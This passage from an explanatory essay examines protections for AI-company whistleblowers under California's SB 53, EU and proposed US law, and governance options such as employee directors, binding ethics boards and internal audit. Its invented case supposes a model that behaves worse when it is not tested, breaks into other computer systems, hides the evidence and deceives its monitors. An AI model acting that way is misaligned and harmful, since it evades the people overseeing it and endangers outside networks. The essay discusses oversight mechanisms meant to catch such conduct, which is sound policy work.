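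The wording seems to require the company to share the reports themselves, not a summary. If so, managers could no longer soften a warning before it reached the board. The reports, like a safety committee's minutes, could help either side in an oversight suit.

The law does not say who must run the channel. A company could give the job to its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, and nothing explicitly stops it from trying to identify the person who reported. LawAI also found that an employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs "reasonable cause to believe" in the danger to be protected from retaliation. Someone who reports an honest but poorly founded worry could lose their anonymity and have no claim under this section if the company retaliates.

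An employee who sues must show that their report probably contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way anyway. A judge can issue a temporary order against retaliation and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees. These protections are much stronger than the state's fine, which is at most $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of $500 million.

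### Two engineers

In the invented case, an engineer found that a new model behaved worse in tests it could not detect. Suppose the model also broke into other computer systems during those tests and hid the evidence. She believes, with good reason, that it could do the same to hospital networks. Testing for such behaviour is her job, so she is a covered employee. A colleague who maintains the billing software is probably not covered, even though he sees the same records and is just as worried.

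| What they might do | The tester | The billing engineer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tell the head of safety or the attorney general about the danger | Protected | Not protected by SB 53 |
| Report the danger through the anonymous channel | The company must accept it and send monthly updates | The company need not give him access |
| Report that the company has broken SB 53 | Protected | Protected by California's general law |
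| Tell a journalist | No explicit protection | No explicit protection |

The billing engineer's best legal route is to find a breach he can report. If the company had published a statement that the model never did such things, he could report the statement as false. If the model had also deceived its monitors during ordinary work, outside any test designed to provoke this, that could be a critical safety incident, and he could report the company for failing to disclose it in time. But he would need to know the statute fairly well, so it would be easier to tell the tester and hope that she reports it.

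Even her report might reach the directors too late. She found the fault two weeks before release, and the company has to share reports with them only once a quarter. If they received the last batch the day before she found the fault, they might not read her report until about eleven weeks after the release. The company can share it sooner, and she can go to the attorney general immediately, but section 1107.1 doesn't require the company to delay the release.

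### The law in December 2026

SB 53 remains in force. There appears to be no public record of a lawsuit under section 1107.1, and no developer seems to have published how many reports its channel has received. The reports are confidential, so this lack of public information is weak evidence of whether employees use the channels.

It is also unclear what the state would do with a report. The attorney general has no clear mandate to act when nobody has broken a law. The Office of Emergency Services receives the companies' incident reports but lacks clear powers to make the companies change their behaviour. According to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, the attorney general's office announced that it was hiring an AI expert, which should at least help it understand the reports it receives.

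The Trump administration has so far tried to override state AI laws without a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to sue states, a legislative framework in March, and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission in July.

The most direct threat to SB 53 is the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53 as one of the bill's targets. Those areas don't include whistleblower protection, so section 1107.1 might survive. But the billing engineer's protection depends on there being a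 breach to report, and the bill could remove the state rules he would rely on. California's general law also covers breaches of federal statutes, so he might lose little if the federal duties were as broad. In November, Trahan proposed changing the bill to allow state laws that are more protective.

### Europe and Congress

The European Union's AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. This protection was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the AI Office had already opened a reporting channel. The directive covers contractors, former staff and shareholders as well as employees, and in some emergencies it protects people who go public. Reports must be acknowledged within seven days and given substantive feedback within three months (Ganz and Koch, *AI Whistleblowing Law*, 2026). But the person must be reporting a breach of the law, so the tester's warning about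 a dangerous but legal model might not qualify. The directive also does little for an engineer whose employer is in San Francisco.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill that gap. It would protect an employee who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no law has been broken. It has no threshold of 50 casualties and no list of ways the harm must happen. The billing engineer would probably be protected on the same terms as the tester.

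In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) prefer this standard to California's. They are advocates, and Koch runs an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, but they are right that the phrase is not radical. Federal law has used it for government employees for decades.

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. By mid-October the House had passed its version of that bill, but the Senate's had got no further than committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). Neither the Act nor the amendment appears to have become law by early December. Obernolte and Trahan also included whistleblower protections in a broader draft in June (Future of Privacy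 Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*), but the July summary of their FRONTIER Act lists none.

### Employee directors and a second chamber

A whistleblower can tell the directors about a danger but has no vote on what they do next. The sociologist Isabelle Ferreras thinks this is not enough. In *Ethical and Safe AI Development* (2025), she argues that companies can offset whistleblower protection with generous exit packages and confidentiality agreements, and that regulators always know less about AI than the people building it. She would therefore give those people a share of control.

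One proposal would add a second chamber, elected by the workers, alongside the board that represents shareholders. The two would jointly choose the top managers, and each could veto major strategic decisions. A milder version would have employees elect some members of the existing board. An elected director could hear about a tester's finding informally and raise it with the other directors the same week.

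The OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders, Alphabet's founders and Musk could each refuse either version at their own company, although Anthropic's employees already have a limited vote through Class E stock. California could not easily impose one, because courts decide questions about a company's board under the law of the state where it is incorporated. Congress could. In 2018 Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced a bill that would have let employees elect 40% of the directors of very large companies, but it never came to a vote.

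A workers' chamber with a veto could block board decisions, including a pause in AI development. If OpenAI had had such a chamber in November 2023, 97% of the staff would presumably have wanted it to veto Altman's dismissal. Ferreras compares shareholders to the House of Lords and workers to a missing House of Commons, but many workers at AI developers are also shareholders.

A defender of a standing chamber could reply that it would have changed the events leading up to the revolt. The directors would have had to explain themselves to elected representatives before the announcement, and those representatives could have questioned Murati and Sutskever. Staff could also have voted in secret rather than signing in view of their colleagues. The veto problem has a simpler remedy, which is to let the chamber block a release but not a delay.

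### Evidence from German boards

The best evidence on employee directors comes from Germany. Employees there elect a third of the supervisory board at companies with more than 500 workers and half at companies with more than 2,000. This board appoints and dismisses the managers. As Ferreras notes, the shareholders' side chooses the chair, who has the tie-breaking vote, so employees cannot block a decision even with half the seats.

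The most convincing study of employee directors is *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021). Germany used to require most stock corporations, including small ones, to give employees a third of the board seats. In August 1994 it dropped the rule for new companies with fewer than 500 workers but kept it for existing ones. The economists compared companies incorporated shortly before and shortly after the change, and checked the result against limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect. They found no effect on wages or on workers' share of the company's income. Investment was, if anything, higher in companies with employee directors.

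Findings are less uniform for companies where employees hold half the board seats. Gorton and Schmid (2004), in *Capital, Labor, and the Firm*, found that shares of these companies traded at a 31% discount to shares of companies with one-third employee representation. The companies with equal representation are also larger, so the comparison doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of the employee directors. Kim, Maug and Schneider (2018), in *Labor Representation in Governance as an Insurance Mechanism*, found that equal representation better protected skilled workers from layoffs during industry slumps. These workers accepted wages about 3.3% lower, in effect paying an insurance premium.

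None of these studies measured safety, and the 1994 comparison covers mostly small companies in which employee directors could always be outvoted. But the comparison is evidence against the fear that a few such directors would drive away investment.

The layoff study is more worrying for AI developers because it suggests that employee directors with enough seats protect what employees have at stake. In a German factory that is mainly their jobs, but at an AI developer it includes their shares. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, with 44% to 57% of it (roughly $245,000 to $317,000) in equity. An engineer holding $1 million in stock would lose $50,000 if a delayed model cut the share price by 5%.

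Coxon's resignation from Anthropic suggests that large equity stakes would not make every employee director vote for speed. But the German results don't show how often people would vote against their own financial interests. They support employee directors more as a source of information than as a counterweight to profit. A company could try to get that information at less risk by giving one elected director full access to safety reports, the right to put items on the agenda, and pay in cash rather than equity.

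### An ethics board with binding powers

*How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, considers an external ethics board that would be a separate legal entity, with a contract making its decisions binding on the company. Staff could bring concerns to the board, and it could review a model before release, commission an outside test, and veto or delay the release. An internal ethics board would find information more easily, but managers or directors could disband it, and its members would be less protected if they objected to a profitable plan.

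When the paper appeared in 2023, only Meta's Oversight Board could make binding decisions, and it ruled on Facebook and Instagram posts, not on AI models. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee now has a similar power through a contractual right of approval, but its members are Foundation directors, not outsiders. What happened at Axon, which makes tasers, is more usual. In 2022 it announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, and nine of the eleven members resigned.

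Management could block an external board by refusing to sign the contract, and Schuett and colleagues expect many companies to do so. A company that did sign could still break the agreement, and Schuett and colleagues concede that the worst legal consequence would be contractual liability. If the penalty were $100 million and delaying a model's release would cost $300 million, the company might pay the penalty and release it anyway.

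The contract could set a much larger penalty, though a court might refuse to enforce one that looked like a punishment. Publicity would probably deter the company more. The ethics board could publish its objection and its members could resign, and the company would have to explain to customers and regulators why it had ignored reviewers whose decisions it had agreed to follow. This would work better if the contract required the company to publish every veto. OpenAI's memorandum has no such requirement.

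### An internal audit team

Directors could also employ people to check what managers tell them. Schuett and colleagues describe internal audit as a possible "independent ally" for part-time directors. An internal audit team tests whether the company's controls work. To keep the team independent, its head usually reports to a committee of directors, who should also appoint the head, set their pay and decide whether to dismiss them.

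At an AI developer, auditors could compare the paper sent to the board with the original test results. In the invented case, they would have found the tester's warning even if she had been too nervous to report it. They could also repeat a sample of evaluations and check whether staff had followed the published safety framework. Such audits can catch faults that nobody at the company has noticed, the problem Kokotajlo described, but only if the auditors know enough about models to recognise them.

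This is the easiest of the three proposals to adopt, because a majority of the board can set up the team without changing the charter or asking shareholders. Managers could still weaken the team by limiting its access or budget, and founders who control the board could vote against creating it.

The record of internal audits in other industries is a reason for caution. Ganz and Koch cite research in which whistleblowers uncovered 40% of fraud and internal audits only 16.5%. Internal auditors tend to check whether people followed a procedure, and an AI developer may follow its procedure perfectly and still miss a dangerous ability. The auditors are also employees, and often own shares in the company. But someone still has to investigate what whistleblowers report, and audits are a useful addition if the 16.5% were cases that nobody had reported.

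An audit team could also run the anonymous channel that SB 53 requires. Ganz and Koch recommend that the channel be independent of executives and company lawyers, and ideally that the board govern it. If the auditors received the tester's report, they could check the records that day and call the chair of the safety committee before the release, without waiting for the quarterly report.
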